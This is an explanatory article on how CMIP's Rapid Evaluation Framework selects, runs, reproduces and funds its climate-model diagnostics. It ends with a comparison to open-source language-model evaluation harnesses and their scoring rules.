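CMIP's description of the REF does not give the number of CMIP7 models on the dashboard. In September 2026 it still referred to CMIP6 and CMIP6Plus output, with CMIP7 to follow "in due course". The software could not download published CMIP7 data until 23 October, according to the release notes from Climate-REF (2026). Some output was still on its way to the archive in mid-November, as EERIE noted. The dashboard therefore probably covered few CMIP7 models at that point, and certainly far fewer than centres intend to submit.

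Under a rule CMIP has adopted for this early period, nobody should use the REF to draw conclusions about the CMIP7 models as a group until it includes at least three models and three centres, with at least one run of each model. Above that minimum, the dashboard shows a warning that the results are preliminary. CMIP will remove the warning when the numbers of models and centres both exceed 20.

The number of centres is likely to matter more than the number of models. Several centres submit more than one model, so the REF could have output from more than 20 models but only ten or twelve centres. Requiring more than 20 centres is a sensible precaution because the first to publish may not be typical. They may have more staff or faster computers, and their models may share components. An early average could shift considerably when the other centres publish.

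The warning matters less to someone interested in a single model. If a simulation has too little rain over the Amazon, that error is the same whether the dashboard has three models or thirty. The number of models matters for claims such as "CMIP7 models simulate rainfall better than CMIP6 models", or for judging whether one model's error is unusually large.

Even after CMIP removes the warning, some diagnostics may cover far fewer than 20 models. Four of the 25 measure how strongly a model responds to carbon dioxide and cannot use the historical simulation. Centres typically publish their historical simulations and projections first, so these four may gain models slowly. Two of them also use experiments driven by carbon emissions, which only a model with a carbon cycle can run. CMIP's rule does not specify whether the threshold applies to each diagnostic separately, so users should check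 how many models a particular box plot includes.

In practice, "every submitted model" means every model that a centre has registered and published in the correct format, with the variables and experiments that a given diagnostic needs. A model can be missing from a chart because its centre is late, a label is wrong, or the model does not simulate the process in question. None of these reasons means that the model is poor, so a planner who picks only from the models on the dashboard may overlook a suitable one.

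## Deciding which diagnostics are included

A fault in a climate model shows up on the REF's dashboard only if one of the 25 diagnostics measures it. None of them covers heatwaves, so a model with realistic average temperatures but far too few heatwaves would look good there. Whoever picks the diagnostics therefore influences what people believe about the models, and probably also which faults the modelling centres correct first.

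CMIP left the choice of diagnostics to its Model Benchmarking Task Team, a group of scientists that the CMIP Panel recruited in late 2022. The team began by reviewing existing evaluation software. It then saw an opportunity to connect that software to the archive, as respondents to a survey of the CMIP6 community had requested earlier that year.

### From surveys to a list

In May 2024 the team asked modelling centres, subscribers to CMIP's mailing lists and people on social media what the new framework should do, and received 152 responses in eleven days. Hoffman and colleagues report that respondents asked for quality control, a clear record of where the data came from, and several software tools instead of one. Some also wanted the framework to accept output that had not gone through CMOR, perhaps with AI doing the reformatting. The developers didn't take up that idea. In June the team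 asked centres which evaluation tools they used and whether they would run a common framework on their own computers.

Neither survey settled which diagnostics to include. On 9 September 2024, CMIP surveyed modellers, modelling centres, and providers of reference data and data infrastructure on that question (CMIP, 2026). It received 53 responses, a small number for a project of its size. The respondents were mostly people who produce models and data, so those who rely on the results, such as river authorities, had less say.

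The team combined the responses with its own suggestions. Hoffman and colleagues say Birgit Hassler of DLR led the final selection. They don't say how many people asked for each diagnostic or how the team weighed those requests against its own suggestions.

Observation specialists discussed the list separately with the team in October 2024, at a meeting of the European Space Agency's Climate Change Initiative, which produces long satellite records. As a result, the team added ozone metrics to existing diagnostics and included two more diagnostics on clouds, presumably the two cloud entries on the present list. One compares how much clouds cool and warm the Earth in models and in satellite measurements. The other plots pairs of variables, such as cloud ice and air temperature, against each other to check whether a model relates them realistically. A similar meeting with hydrologists might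 have led to different additions.

CMIP (2024) published the list on 5 December, less than three months after asking for views. By then, programmers were already working on the REF.

### How existing code shaped the list

The team chose ESMValTool, the PCMDI Metrics Package, ILAMB and IOMB because they were open source and fairly mature, and together covered the five themes of CMIP's data request. It planned about five or six diagnostics per theme. A rough quota like this stops diagnostics for the atmosphere, which has some of the best observations, from crowding out those for the land and the ocean. The list changed when the developers tried to implement the diagnostics.

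| Theme | Original list | First version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean and sea ice | 6 | 5 | Lost ocean heat content |
| Land and land ice | 7 | 8 | Gained precipitation minus evaporation |
| Atmosphere | 7 | 5 | Lost one diagnostic to the land theme and one to the El Niño diagnostic |
| Earth system | 5 | 5 | None |
| Impacts and adaptation | 4 | 2 | Lost Rossby waves and ensemble spread |
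| **Total** | **29** | **25** | |

The team dropped three diagnostics because none of the four packages had code to calculate them. The first is ocean heat content, the amount of heat stored in the sea. The ocean absorbs about nine-tenths of the extra heat from global warming, so a model can have the right surface temperature and still store the wrong amount of heat below. The second is high-amplitude Rossby waves, which are large bends in the jet stream that can hold a heatwave or a wet spell in place. The third is ensemble spread, the range of results across several runs of one model.

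All three are familiar to climate scientists, so the obstacle was programming time rather than doubt about their value. Before dropping the diagnostics for Rossby waves and ensemble spread, the team consulted the leaders of the data request's impacts group and the co-chairs of an advisory board on climate impacts and services, who agreed to the cuts. The theme closest to planners' needs lost half its diagnostics, although Hoffman and colleagues name climate impact researchers among the REF's main users. The remaining two cover temperature and rainfall at given levels of global warming, and the conditions that favour fires.

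When two packages had different methods for the same diagnostic, the team chose the one that needed less computing and fewer variables. Hoffman and colleagues give the double belt of tropical rain as an example. This rule keeps the REF fast and lets it test models whose centres saved only part of the requested output, but it can also lead to a less informative method. Suppose one package finds the second rain belt from rainfall alone, while another also uses winds and sea temperatures to show why the belt forms. The team would choose the first method, and a developer who wanted the explanation would have to run the other package separately.

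The team also restricted the first version to monthly averages, except for snow cover, where the published list names a daily variable. Monthly averages hide most extreme weather. If one week in July is 8°C warmer than normal and the rest of the month is normal, the monthly average rises by less than 2°C. A July that is slightly too warm every day could produce the same average. The REF therefore cannot evaluate storm tracks, tropical cyclones or the weather patterns that block the usual westerly winds. The Madden–Julian Oscillation also needs more frequent data because its cycle is short. It appears in the published name of a diagnostic on climate variability, but the monthly data listed for that diagnostic are too coarse to measure it.

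The restriction to monthly data led to a different method for fires. Fire danger indices normally use daily or hourly weather, but the REF's fire diagnostic uses monthly weather and vegetation data to estimate how strongly different conditions control the area burned. Hoffman and colleagues describe support for daily and more frequent data as a significant advance for a later version.

### Getting a diagnostic into a single package

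Adding a diagnostic to one of the packages is easier than adding one to the REF, because a package can include competing methods. A scientist who has developed a diagnostic for ESMValTool proposes it to the project and submits the code. Reviewers then check the programming and the science before the diagnostic can enter an official release. They must decide whether it is sound, but not whether it matters more than an existing one. If two scientists disagree about how to measure a monsoon, ESMValTool can include both methods, and users can choose between them in their recipes.

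This route favours subjects that interest people with the time and skill to write code. If no scientist has written a diagnostic, it will not be included, even if many planners want it and the project is fully open to contributions.

The El Niño metrics in the PCMDI Metrics Package came instead from specialists working through CLIVAR, the research programme on climate variability, who agreed on a set that Yann Planton and others published in 2021. A set like this is more likely to cover a phenomenon systematically than a collection of individual contributions, and a modelling centre that dislikes its results can't easily dismiss them as reflecting one scientist's preference. But El Niño specialists can't settle whether El Niño deserves a place on a short list ahead of soil moisture. The Model Benchmarking Task Team had to make that kind of comparison, which no statistical test could settle,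 for the REF.

### Independence from the modelling centres

Many of the people who chose the diagnostics or maintain the packages work at institutions that build climate models. The table below combines the task team's membership, as listed by CMIP, with each institution's models and packages.

| Institution | Model it builds or helps to build | Task team member | REF package it leads or co-leads |
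|---|---|---|---|
| DLR (Germany) | EMAC | Birgit Hassler, co-lead | ESMValTool |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory (US) | E3SM | Forrest Hoffman, co-lead | ILAMB, IOMB |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (US) | E3SM | Jiwoo Lee | PCMDI Metrics Package |
| Met Office (UK) | HadGEM3, UKESM | Ed Blockley | ESMValTool |
| Environment and Climate Change Canada | CanESM | Elizaveta Malinina | None |
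| National Center for Atmospheric Research (US) | CESM | Brian Medeiros | None |
| CMCC Foundation (Italy) | CMCC-ESM | Enrico Scoccimarro | None |
| Institute of Atmospheric Sciences and Climate (Italy) | EC-Earth | Valerio Lembo | None |
| ACCESS-NRI (Australia) | ACCESS | Romain Beucher, since 2025 | None |
| NORCE (Norway) | NorESM | Jerry Tjiputra, since 2025 | None |

Of the 14 people who served on the team between 2022 and 2024, when it drew up the list, eight worked at institutions in the table. The other six came from four universities and two companies. The leader of the REF's programmers also came from one of those companies, Climate Resource. The Netherlands eScience Center, which helps maintain ESMValTool, doesn't build climate models either. The CMIP Panel, which approved the REF's design, has one co-chair from the Met Office and another from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory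 in Princeton (CMIP, 2026), which builds its own models.

It is hard to avoid having model developers choose the diagnostics, because they know which faults are common and which tests can detect them, and few scientists outside the modelling centres have the same experience. The centres also compete with each other, so a diagnostic that favoured one model would annoy the others.

The list shows little sign of a more plausible danger, which is that model builders would agree to leave out tests on which all their models do badly. It includes the loss of Arctic sea ice per degree of warming, which CMIP models systematically underestimate, and the double belt of tropical rain, a fault many of them share. Two diagnostics are specifically for clouds, which are notoriously difficult to simulate.

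Some centres may have an unintended advantage. All eight land diagnostics come from ILAMB, which has helped to guide the development of the land components of two American models, E3SM and CESM. The developers of these models have had years to find and correct the errors that ILAMB measures, unlike a centre that first encounters ILAMB through the REF. If the two models now simulate land better, their good results are fair, but those results may be a weaker guide to aspects of the land that ILAMB doesn't test.

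Organisations that supply observations have interests too. The European Space Agency helps fund the REF and hosts the CMIP office. According to the ESA Climate Office's *New tool accelerates climate model assessment*, the agency's datasets also contribute to the REF. The ozone metrics use one of these datasets. The agency has a reason to want its satellite records used, though this doesn't make them poor references.

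Because the code is open, an outsider can see how a diagnostic works, run it with different observations and publish the result. A formula that unfairly favoured one model would be hard to hide from rival centres. The team also published its rule for overlapping methods, so anyone can argue that the rule is wrong or that the team misapplied it.

Open code can't reveal bias in which diagnostics were left out. It shows how the REF calculates leaf area, for example, but not whether another test would have been more useful. Hoffman and colleagues give a rationale for every diagnostic, but they mostly explain why the subject matters and seldom why the team preferred that diagnostic to an alternative. A public list of rejected proposals, with reasons, would help. CMIP describes a similar log for the CMIP Panel's own decisions, which records the proposals the Panel accepted and rejected.

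Once the list is published, centres also know which diagnostics they could tune their models to. Hoffman and colleagues argue that no physical model could be tuned to the whole set, and that real improvements have to come from understanding why a model goes wrong. But a centre could still concentrate on the handful of diagnostics its funders care about, or improve its model's monthly averages while neglecting errors in daily rainfall. Testing models on variables and timescales outside the REF would help to expose both problems.

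### The panel that will decide in future

The task team planned an interim steering panel to oversee the REF, and CMIP at one point promised the panel for early 2025. In August 2026 Hoffman and colleagues wrote that a steering panel was still being formed. CMIP's *Open call for Climate-Rapid Evaluation Framework Panel members* (2026) sought two co-chairs and up to 13 other members, took applications from 1 July to 14 August, and scheduled the first meeting for September. CMIP doesn't appear to have announced the members, so it is unclear whether the panel has started work.

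The World Climate Research Programme's project on Earth System Modelling and Observations (ESMO) makes the appointments. Five reviewers from ESMO, the task team and groups working on observations and data infrastructure first assess the applications without seeing the candidates' names. They then review the full applications of shortlisted candidates and make recommendations to ESMO's steering group, which makes the final decision. Reviewers must declare conflicts of interest. They may still score candidates with whom they have a conflict, but the organisers can disregard those scores.

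The panel will have considerable power over the public version of the REF:

- It will write the criteria for including packages, diagnostics, metrics and reference datasets.
- It will endorse new diagnostics, including some for which a suitable reference dataset doesn't exist yet.
- It will control changes to diagnostics already in the REF.
- It will oversee technical development and limit the REF's growth to what the computers can handle.

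The first list depended on what the packages could already calculate, a weakness the second power could correct. If the panel endorsed a diagnostic before the observations were ready, data providers would know which observations to work on.

The call for applications separates the panel from the REF's developers more clearly than from the modelling centres. It says members should not work on building the REF, and suggests that developers apply instead to co-chair a technical operations team. Voting members of other panels in the World Climate Research Programme are ineligible. But the call does not exclude employees of modelling centres, and it lists experience in climate modelling or model analysis among the qualifications. Members must have an employer and receive no pay for the work. Co-chairs will need to spend at least 15% of full-time hours on it at first. Large institutions can spare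 people more easily than small ones, and many of the large institutions in this field build models. Reserving seats for people who use climate projections, or limiting the number of members from modelling centres, would make the panel more independent.

The new panel's authority over matters that concern CMIP is also uncertain. According to O'Rourke's early 2026 presentation, *CMIP*, the panel will approve new diagnostics, datasets and packages but defer to the CMIP Panel on anything related to CMIP, which could include most of the current dashboard. The call for applications gives CMIP a seat on the new panel but does not specify who prevails if CMIP and the new panel disagree.

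Until the panel starts work, anyone can post an idea for a diagnostic on a public GitHub board, where CMIP has set aside a section for requests from IPCC authors. Centres and researchers don't need permission to add a diagnostic to their own copy of the REF. Hoffman and colleagues expect the additions that people share to become strong candidates for the public version. This gives an advantage to groups with programmers, as in ESMValTool, but it also lets the panel see whether a diagnostic works before endorsing it.

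The panel's tasks, as listed in the call, also include advocating for funding and identifying resources. Hoffman and colleagues expect that contributors will probably have to find their own funding. The panel could put ocean heat content back on the list at its first meeting, but someone would still have to write the code and pay for the work.

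## Keeping results reproducible and the software maintained

A hydrologist may want to remake a report's map of rainfall errors a year later, perhaps to add a new model. By then a modelling centre may have replaced its files, the observations may have a newer version, and the evaluation software will have changed several times. To get the same map, the hydrologist needs the original data, code and settings, and a computing environment that can still run the old code.

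### What a second person needs

The recipe for average air temperature shown earlier contains settings such as the grid, the regridding scheme and the years. But it doesn't specify a version of the CanESM5 files, so ESMValTool uses the latest it can find. If the Canadian centre corrected its files between two runs, the same recipe could produce different maps. ESMValTool therefore saves a second copy of the recipe after each run, with the version numbers filled in.

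The filled-in copy is even more useful when a recipe doesn't name its models. For example, the recipe for the IPCC's sea surface temperature figure, also used in the speed tests, averages all available CMIP6 models, according to ESMValTool's *Changelog*. A university with 20 of those models would get a different average from one with 33, and the two filled-in recipes would show which models each had used.

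Someone reproducing a result must also be able to obtain the data. ESMValTool does not include observational datasets. Righi and colleagues explain that it sorts them into tiers, the third of which is for datasets that require registration or a request to their authors. The example recipe lists ERA5 in that tier. Users of the PCMDI Metrics Package have to email its developers for the supporting datasets, according to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *PCMDI Metrics Package*. The REF's results are easier to reproduce in this respect because its reference datasets have open licences.

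Old code is usually easy to find. The developers of ESMValTool and the REF deposit their releases in Zenodo, a public archive that gives each one a permanent identifier. Preserving the computing environment is harder. ESMValTool relies on separate packages for regridding, unit conversion and maps, and a new version of any of them can change a result or stop a recipe from running. Its developers maintain a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package in a working installation. Centres can run the REF in containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs.

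Two computers running identical code may give slightly different numbers. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding thousands of cells in a different order can change the last digits. Climate-REF's *Changelog* (2026) describes an example diagnostic whose global means differed by about a millionth between types of computer, until the developers switched to more precise arithmetic. By default, the REF's tests now accept relative differences of up to one part in 100,000. For a temperature of 287 K, that is about 0.003 K, which is too small to see on a map.

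### Provenance records and citations

ESMValTool attaches a provenance record to every plot and data file it produces, and also saves the record separately. It uses W3C-PROV, a general standard for describing the origin of data, so other programs can read the records too. For the temperature map, with a plotting script added to the recipe, the record would contain information like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
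|---|---|
| Labels copied from the input files | Model CanESM5, historical simulation, run r1i1p1f1 |
| Preprocessor settings | 3° grid, area-weighted regridding, mean over the full period |
| Settings of the diagnostic script | Colour scale from −10°C to 30°C |
| Software | Version numbers |
| Credits | Authors of the recipe, papers to cite, projects that paid for the work |
| Subject tags | Atmosphere, climatology |

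If two scientists get different maps, they can compare the records and may find, for instance, that one of them used linear regridding. The tags let users sort a website with thousands of plots by subject. But the scientists still need the data and a working installation to repeat the analysis, and they still have to judge whether a 3° grid was a sensible choice.

Published code also lets readers check how a calculation was made. Working Group I of the IPCC, which assesses the physical science, put the code for many figures in its 2021 report on GitHub. A figure is more likely to stay reproducible if it is also an ESMValTool recipe, because the developers adapt recipes to new versions of the software, whereas archived code stays as it was when it was published.

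IPCC authors also have to cite their data, which is awkward when a single figure uses thousands of files. The sea surface temperature figure drew on 3,708. According to Hoffman and colleagues, an IPCC group on data support wants every figure caption in the next report to include one reference, called a Complex Citation Object, that leads to a full list of the data behind the figure.

This works only if each item on the list has a permanent identifier. The REF therefore requires one for every file of reference data and another for the collection the file belongs to. For CMIP7 output, the citation covers everything a model contributed to one experiment, and a list of file identifiers narrows it to the data in the figure. A caption can then credit a centre for its historical simulation while showing that the authors used only the rainfall from one run. The REF's developers are leading work on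 the template that IPCC authors will use to supply these details.

PCMDI instead keeps the results themselves. Its archive of computed metrics is versioned, so a centre can still use last year's figures even if PCMDI has since recalculated them. PCMDI notes that the package has stored extensive provenance information in its result files since version 1.1.2. The numbers take up very little space and remain readable after the code that produced them has stopped working, although by then they are hard to check.

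The REF's public results also need version numbers, because they can change even when the models don't. On 23 October 2026 its developers adopted changes from ESMValTool 2.15. The El Niño diagnostics now use a newer version of one of their reference datasets, and the average ozone profiles now cover 1990 to 2000 instead of 2005 to 2014. Anyone who cites a number from the dashboard should therefore give the date and the version of the diagnostic.

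The version numbers also let developers start a rerun after correcting the code, which the REF's hashes can't do. When developers raise a diagnostic's version number, the REF recalculates the existing results the next time it runs.

### Review and testing before a release

Ecosyste.ms' *ESMValTool* gives an idea of how much reviewing the project requires. By November 2026, technical reviewers had approved 129 proposed changes and scientific reviewers had approved 101. Finding reviewers can be difficult. Another 24 proposals were labelled "looking for technical reviewer" and 20 "looking for scientific reviewer", though some of these labels may be out of date.

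Automatic tests supplement the reviews. When version 2.0 came out, a server tested ESMValCore after every change, and a separate service scanned the Python code for likely mistakes. The automatic checks on diagnostic scripts mainly covered the form of the code, so they could catch a missing bracket but not a script that averaged the wrong months.

Running whole recipes is a more realistic test. DLR tests new versions at the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ) before release. Since version 2.6.0, developers have also had a tool that compares a recipe's output with output from an earlier run, according to the ESMValTool release notes. If a map from the new version differs from the old one, someone has to work out whether the cause is a new mistake, a deliberate correction or harmless rounding.

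The REF's developers also compare new results with stored ones, called baselines. When a proposed change alters a baseline, a program produces a report showing the old and new images side by side. For data files, the report gives the largest difference and the number of cells affected. A reviewer can then see, for example, that a small correction to the sea ice code has unexpectedly changed the ice around Antarctica.

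In September 2026 the developers fixed a fault in the REF's integration tests, which had been passing even when the test data were missing or out of date.

### A repeatable result can be wrong

Baselines only reveal changes. If the stored result contains a mistake, the test will pass for as long as the mistake remains and raise an alarm when somebody corrects it. The REF's release notes for autumn 2026 include several faults that would have given the same wrong answer every time:

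| Date of the fix | Fault | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October | Two diagnostics swapped the model's series with the observed one for some models | A model with too little sea ice appears to have too much |
| 27 October | A diagnostic of regional trends could report the observed trend as the model's | A poor model appears to match the observations exactly |
| 2 November | Some results listed the wrong input data | A correct number appears with the names of unrelated datasets |

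The swap affected only models whose names come alphabetically after that of the observational dataset, which is OSI-450 for sea ice. Suppose that the observed ice covers 6 million square kilometres and two models, MPI-ESM1-2-HR and UKESM1-0-LL, each simulate 5 million. The diagnostic would correctly show that MPI-ESM1-2-HR has 1 million too little, but it would show UKESM1-0-LL as having 1 million too much. Running it again on another computer would have produced the same error.

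The fault with the input data is worrying in a different way because it made the provenance records unreliable. An IPCC citation based on a faulty record would have credited data that the authors never used. The fault affected versions 0.18.0 to 0.20.3, released between 4 September and 29 October, on installations that used a particular collection of reference data. Installing the corrected version doesn't repair old records. According to Climate-REF, operators also have to back up their database and run a separate repair program.

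Until 23 October, two diagnostics also needlessly left out models whose atmosphere and ocean data had different grid labels, among them the French IPSL models and GFDL-ESM4 from Princeton.

The developers deserve credit for publishing these mistakes in detail, since all new software has faults and few modelling centres publish such a full list for their in-house tools. But the mistakes show that reproducing a figure is a weak test of whether it is right. A stronger test is to calculate the quantity again with independently written code. The REF doesn't do this routinely, since only one package calculates each diagnostic. This avoids duplicate work, but it also means that mistakes can't be found by comparing packages. A centre with a surprising result could run a second package itself, or plot the model's original data and see whether the numbers look plausible.

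### How reproducibility decays

Suppose a scientist published a figure in 2017 using the first version of ESMValTool and wants to update it today. Version 2.0, released in 2020, doesn't accept the old settings file, then called a namelist. The observations may also need converting again, because the new version has stricter labelling requirements. The scientist can either install the old software with its old dependencies or look for a version 2 recipe that does the same analysis.

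The developers moved old analyses to the new version, and the early releases listed by Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of ESMValTool* include some of these recipes. Righi and colleagues got identical results from both versions in their speed comparison, which is encouraging, but the comparison covered only one recipe. The tracker for the current version has 11 issues labelled "broken recipe", so recipes need continual repair even within version 2.

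A bigger threat is software that ESMValTool's developers don't control. Many of the tool's diagnostics were written in NCL, the scripting language of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). On 6 February 2019, NCAR announced that it would adopt Python for future tools and put NCL into maintenance mode. NCAR's *What's coming in the next release of NCL* names version 6.6.2 as the last major release. Its *Open letter to NCL users* explains that budgets and staff were shrinking and that Python could already do much of what NCL did. *November 2020 Update* (Clyne, 2020) again cites limited staffing.

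NCAR told users in its *Pivot to Python FAQ* (2019) that they would probably not have to convert their existing NCL scripts, and promised to fix critical bugs as far as resources allowed. ESMValTool 2.0 came out more than a year after the announcement and still supported NCL. Its developers had to write a special connection to NCL, which can't read the YAML format that the rest of the tool uses.

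Since then, Python has gradually overtaken NCL in ESMValTool's code. Ecosyste.ms recorded NCL as the main language in April 2024 and Python in May 2026. These records don't show how much of the change came from converting or removing NCL scripts and how much from adding Python ones. Some NCL diagnostics remain, however. An example recipe in NCL ran successfully under version 2.11.0 in February 2025, and the project description still listed the language in November 2026.

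DKRZ strongly recommends switching from NCL to Python and warns that it can't guarantee NCL will be available on the successor to Levante, its present supercomputer (*NCL*). Since DLR tests ESMValTool at DKRZ, the developers could lose the ability to test the remaining NCL diagnostics there before a release. NCL's own code had 136 open issues in late 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms.

A container can keep an old script running for years, but few people will be able to repair the script. Deleting it saves work but may leave a published figure without a maintained recipe. Rewriting it in Python is the best solution for a diagnostic that people still use, although this takes a programmer's time and may slightly change the results. Developers should do the rewrite while NCL still runs, because the old script's output is the best test of the new one.

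Packages written in Python can also depend on libraries that need replacing. The PCMDI Metrics Package was always in Python, but early versions depended on a library called CDAT, which the developers later replaced with a newer one, xCDAT. They converted the average climate metrics first, in version 3.0.0, then the modes of variability in 3.4, the Madden–Julian Oscillation in 3.5, and the last of the monsoon metrics in 3.8. Most of this work made little visible difference to users, but without it the package would have become harder and harder to install.

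### Who does the upkeep

A few people maintain each package. The table shows the activity Ecosyste.ms recorded for ESMValTool in late November 2026 and for the PCMDI Metrics Package at the end of October 2025. A commit is one recorded change to the code.

| | ESMValTool | PCMDI Metrics Package |
|---|---|---|
| Latest release at the time | 2.15.0 (28 July 2026) | 4.0.1 (13 October 2025) |
| Open issues | 241 | 43 |
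| Contributors of code in the previous year | 25 | 11 |
| Commits in the previous year | 242 | 496 |
| Share of those commits from the most active contributor | 22% | 77% |
| Commits since the project began | 9,606 | 4,124 |

ESMValTool's figures exclude ESMValCore, which had another 94 open issues in April 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. The figures also include changes made by bots, so fewer than 25 people may have contributed.

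The number of open issues is a poor measure of quality. An issue can be a serious bug, an idea for a new plot or a question from a beginner, and a popular project attracts more of all three. ESMValTool's open issues fell from 348 in April 2024 to 209 in May 2026, then rose to 241. Some of the fall may reflect tidying up, since the project uses a program that marks inactive issues as stale.

ESMValTool averaged almost 1,000 commits a year over nearly ten years, about four times the latest figure. The drop isn't necessarily a sign of neglect, because mature software needs fewer changes and much of the work now takes place in ESMValCore. Still, five people wrote half of the commits. Bouwe Andela of the Netherlands eScience Center leads with 1,360, followed by Valeriu Predoi of the University of Reading, Mattia Righi and Manuel Schlund of DLR, and Javier Vegas-Regidor of the Barcelona Supercomputing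 Center.

Several institutions share the work of releasing ESMValTool. Staff from Barcelona published version 2.12.0, the Swedish Meteorological and Hydrological Institute published version 2.13.0, and DLR published version 2.14.0. If one institution withdrew, people elsewhere would know how to produce a release.

The PCMDI Metrics Package has a core team of five, four of them at Lawrence Livermore. Its leader, Jiwoo Lee, has made almost half of all commits to the project, and is probably also the contributor who made 77% of the latest year's. A small team under one leader can work quickly, and this one made twice as many commits in the year to October 2025 as ESMValTool's developers made in the year to November 2026. But if Lee left suddenly, the others would struggle to maintain the package.

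The REF depends on many of the same people. Hoffman and colleagues credit six people with coding it, including Andela, Lee, and ILAMB's developer, Nathan Collier. Their knowledge of the packages made the REF possible, but Andela's work on it takes time away from ESMValTool. Between 15 July and 12 November 2026, the REF had 17 releases, eight of them in October.

### Who pays

ESMValTool has never had a single permanent funder. Righi and colleagues list seven funding sources for the technical work on version 2.0, of which four were projects under European Union programmes, two were German and one was British. The projects had their own scientific aims, such as better high-resolution models, and supported the software because they needed it.

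ESMValTool has several funders, so it can survive the loss of any one of them. But projects end, and each new proposal has to offer something new. Grant reviewers are more likely to be excited by a diagnostic for marine heatwaves than by converting forty old scripts from NCL.

The US Department of Energy sponsors the PCMDI Metrics Package through its Office of Science. The package is part of the programme at a national laboratory that has studied model evaluation since 1989, so its maintainers don't have to find a new host every few years. However, it depends on one government department.

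CMIP names the European Space Agency and the Department of Energy as funders of the REF. It also lists 11 organisations and software projects that contributed expertise and staff time, including DLR, the eScience Center and Climate Resource. An employer can withdraw staff time, however, when other work becomes more urgent.

The acknowledgements in the paper by Hoffman and colleagues list varied sources of support. The European project ESM2025 supported three of the DLR authors. Money from Veronika Eyring's Leibniz Prize, a German research award, helped pay for two authors at the University of Bremen. British research councils and a newer European project, AI4PEX, supported others.

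Some of this money was already running out when the REF was launched in October 2025, at the final general assembly of ESM2025. AI4PEX now supports at least one scientist previously funded by ESM2025, but such continuity depends on winning the next grant.

The REF is most vulnerable to cuts at the Department of Energy. The department helps fund the framework, pays for work on the PCMDI Metrics Package and supports the Oak Ridge scientists who develop ILAMB and IOMB. Oak Ridge also hosts one of the REF's two main servers; the other is at CEDA in Britain. A large cut could therefore affect the packages, the people who connect them and the computers that run them, all in the same year. ESMValTool would be less exposed, but it can't replace ILAMB's eight land diagnostics without a lot of new work.

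### Can future contributors find their own money?

In August 2026, Hoffman and colleagues wrote that those who sustain and develop the REF "will likely acquire their own funding or support", and that the new steering panel will coordinate the work. CMIP doesn't appear to have announced a dedicated fund for maintenance after the Assessment Fast Track, and its description of the REF doesn't give a budget or an end date for the current support.

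The expectation is reasonable for new diagnostics. ESMValTool grew this way for years. A group studying tropical cyclones has a reason to pay for a cyclone diagnostic, understands the subject better than a central team would, and can include the programming in a research grant. The panel could help poorly funded subjects by telling funders which gaps matter most.

The same arrangement is much less convincing for the shared parts of the REF. Its releases in autumn 2026 dealt with corrupted backups, slow databases, stalled calculations and files that the system couldn't find. Every diagnostic depends on such repairs, yet no research group needs them enough to devote a grant to them. Each new diagnostic also adds work, because somebody has to review it, store its baselines and investigate when a new version of ESMValTool changes its results. A two-year project may pay for writing the code, but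 the REF's maintainers will have to look after it for years after the project ends.

NCL had many users, and NCAR invited them to contribute after 2019, but the language never returned to active development. The REF is in a better position because several institutions know the code and modelling centres have a direct interest in it, but it still needs a few people whose job is to keep it running. The funders could pay for these posts directly, or the modelling centres could share the cost, since they already benefit from the REF. The panel could also ask anyone proposing a diagnostic to name a maintainer and say how long that person's funding will last. This would be inconvenient for applicants, but the panel would know before accepting a diagnostic whether anyone was likely to repair it.

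## How open-source AI evaluation harnesses do the same work

Two widely used open-source evaluation harnesses are the Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. Both test language models, which read text and write replies. Inspect can also test agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line to work through a task in many steps.

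An AI model's benchmark result is often just the percentage of questions it answers correctly. That percentage can depend heavily on how the harness prompts the model and parses its answers, even though it sounds simpler than an ILAMB score.

### From a task file to a result

In EleutherAI's harness, each benchmark normally has a task file, which does a similar job to an ESMValTool recipe and is also in YAML. The file below is for an invented quiz and follows the pattern in LM Evaluation Harness' *Your First Task*:

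```yaml
task: climate_quiz
dataset_path: json
dataset_kwargs:
  data_files:
    test: climate_quiz.json
test_split: test
output_type: multiple_choice
doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_choice: "{{choices}}"
doc_to_target: answer
metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

Each entry in `climate_quiz.json` contains a question, a list of options and the position of the correct option. The harness can also download datasets from the Hugging Face Hub, a public website for AI models and data.

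According to the LM Evaluation Harness's *Concepts & Architecture*, the harness next uses the `doc_to_text` line to turn each question into a prompt, the text that the model receives. For a multiple-choice task like this one, it then sends the model one request per option and gets back the probability that the model would continue the prompt with that option, rather than a written answer.

In other tasks the model writes a reply, and the harness usually has to find the answer in it. A filter might look for the words "The answer is" and keep the number that follows. If the model wrote "That makes 12" instead, the harness would mark it wrong even if 12 was right. Like the fixes in ESMValCore, filters are meant to tidy up the output but can change the result. A task can apply several filters to the same replies and report a result for each, which shows whether the choice of filter changes the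 result.

Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Language Model Evaluation Harness* lists an option, added in July 2025, that removes this reasoning so the harness doesn't mistake a number in it for the answer.

Finally, the harness compares each answer with the correct one and averages the results. It can ask each question several times, but the LM Evaluation Harness' *Scoring & Metrics* warns that only the first answer counts by default. A user who generates 64 answers per question has to change this setting to average the scores of all 64.

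Before a full run, it is worth looking at the prompts. This command tries the quiz on GPT-2, a small and very old model, and prints the prompts for five questions:

```bash
lm-eval run --model hf --model_args pretrained=gpt2 \
    --tasks climate_quiz --write_out --limit 5
```

### One question, two grading rules

Suppose one quiz question is "What causes the seasons?" and the options are "tides" and "tilt of Earth's axis". A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products quickly become tiny, so the harness adds the natural logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum is called the log-likelihood, and the closer it is to zero, the higher the answer's probability.

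| Option | Characters | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| tides | 5 | −4 | −0.8 |
| tilt of Earth's axis (correct) | 20 | −10 | −0.5 |

The LM Evaluation Harness' *Metrics* defines two rules for choosing the model's answer. The raw rule, `acc`, takes the option with the highest log-likelihood, which is "tides". The per-character rule, `acc_norm`, first divides each log-likelihood by the option's length, and takes "tilt of Earth's axis". The same model probabilities therefore give a wrong answer under `acc` and a right one under `acc_norm`. The harness reports both results by default for multiple-choice tasks.

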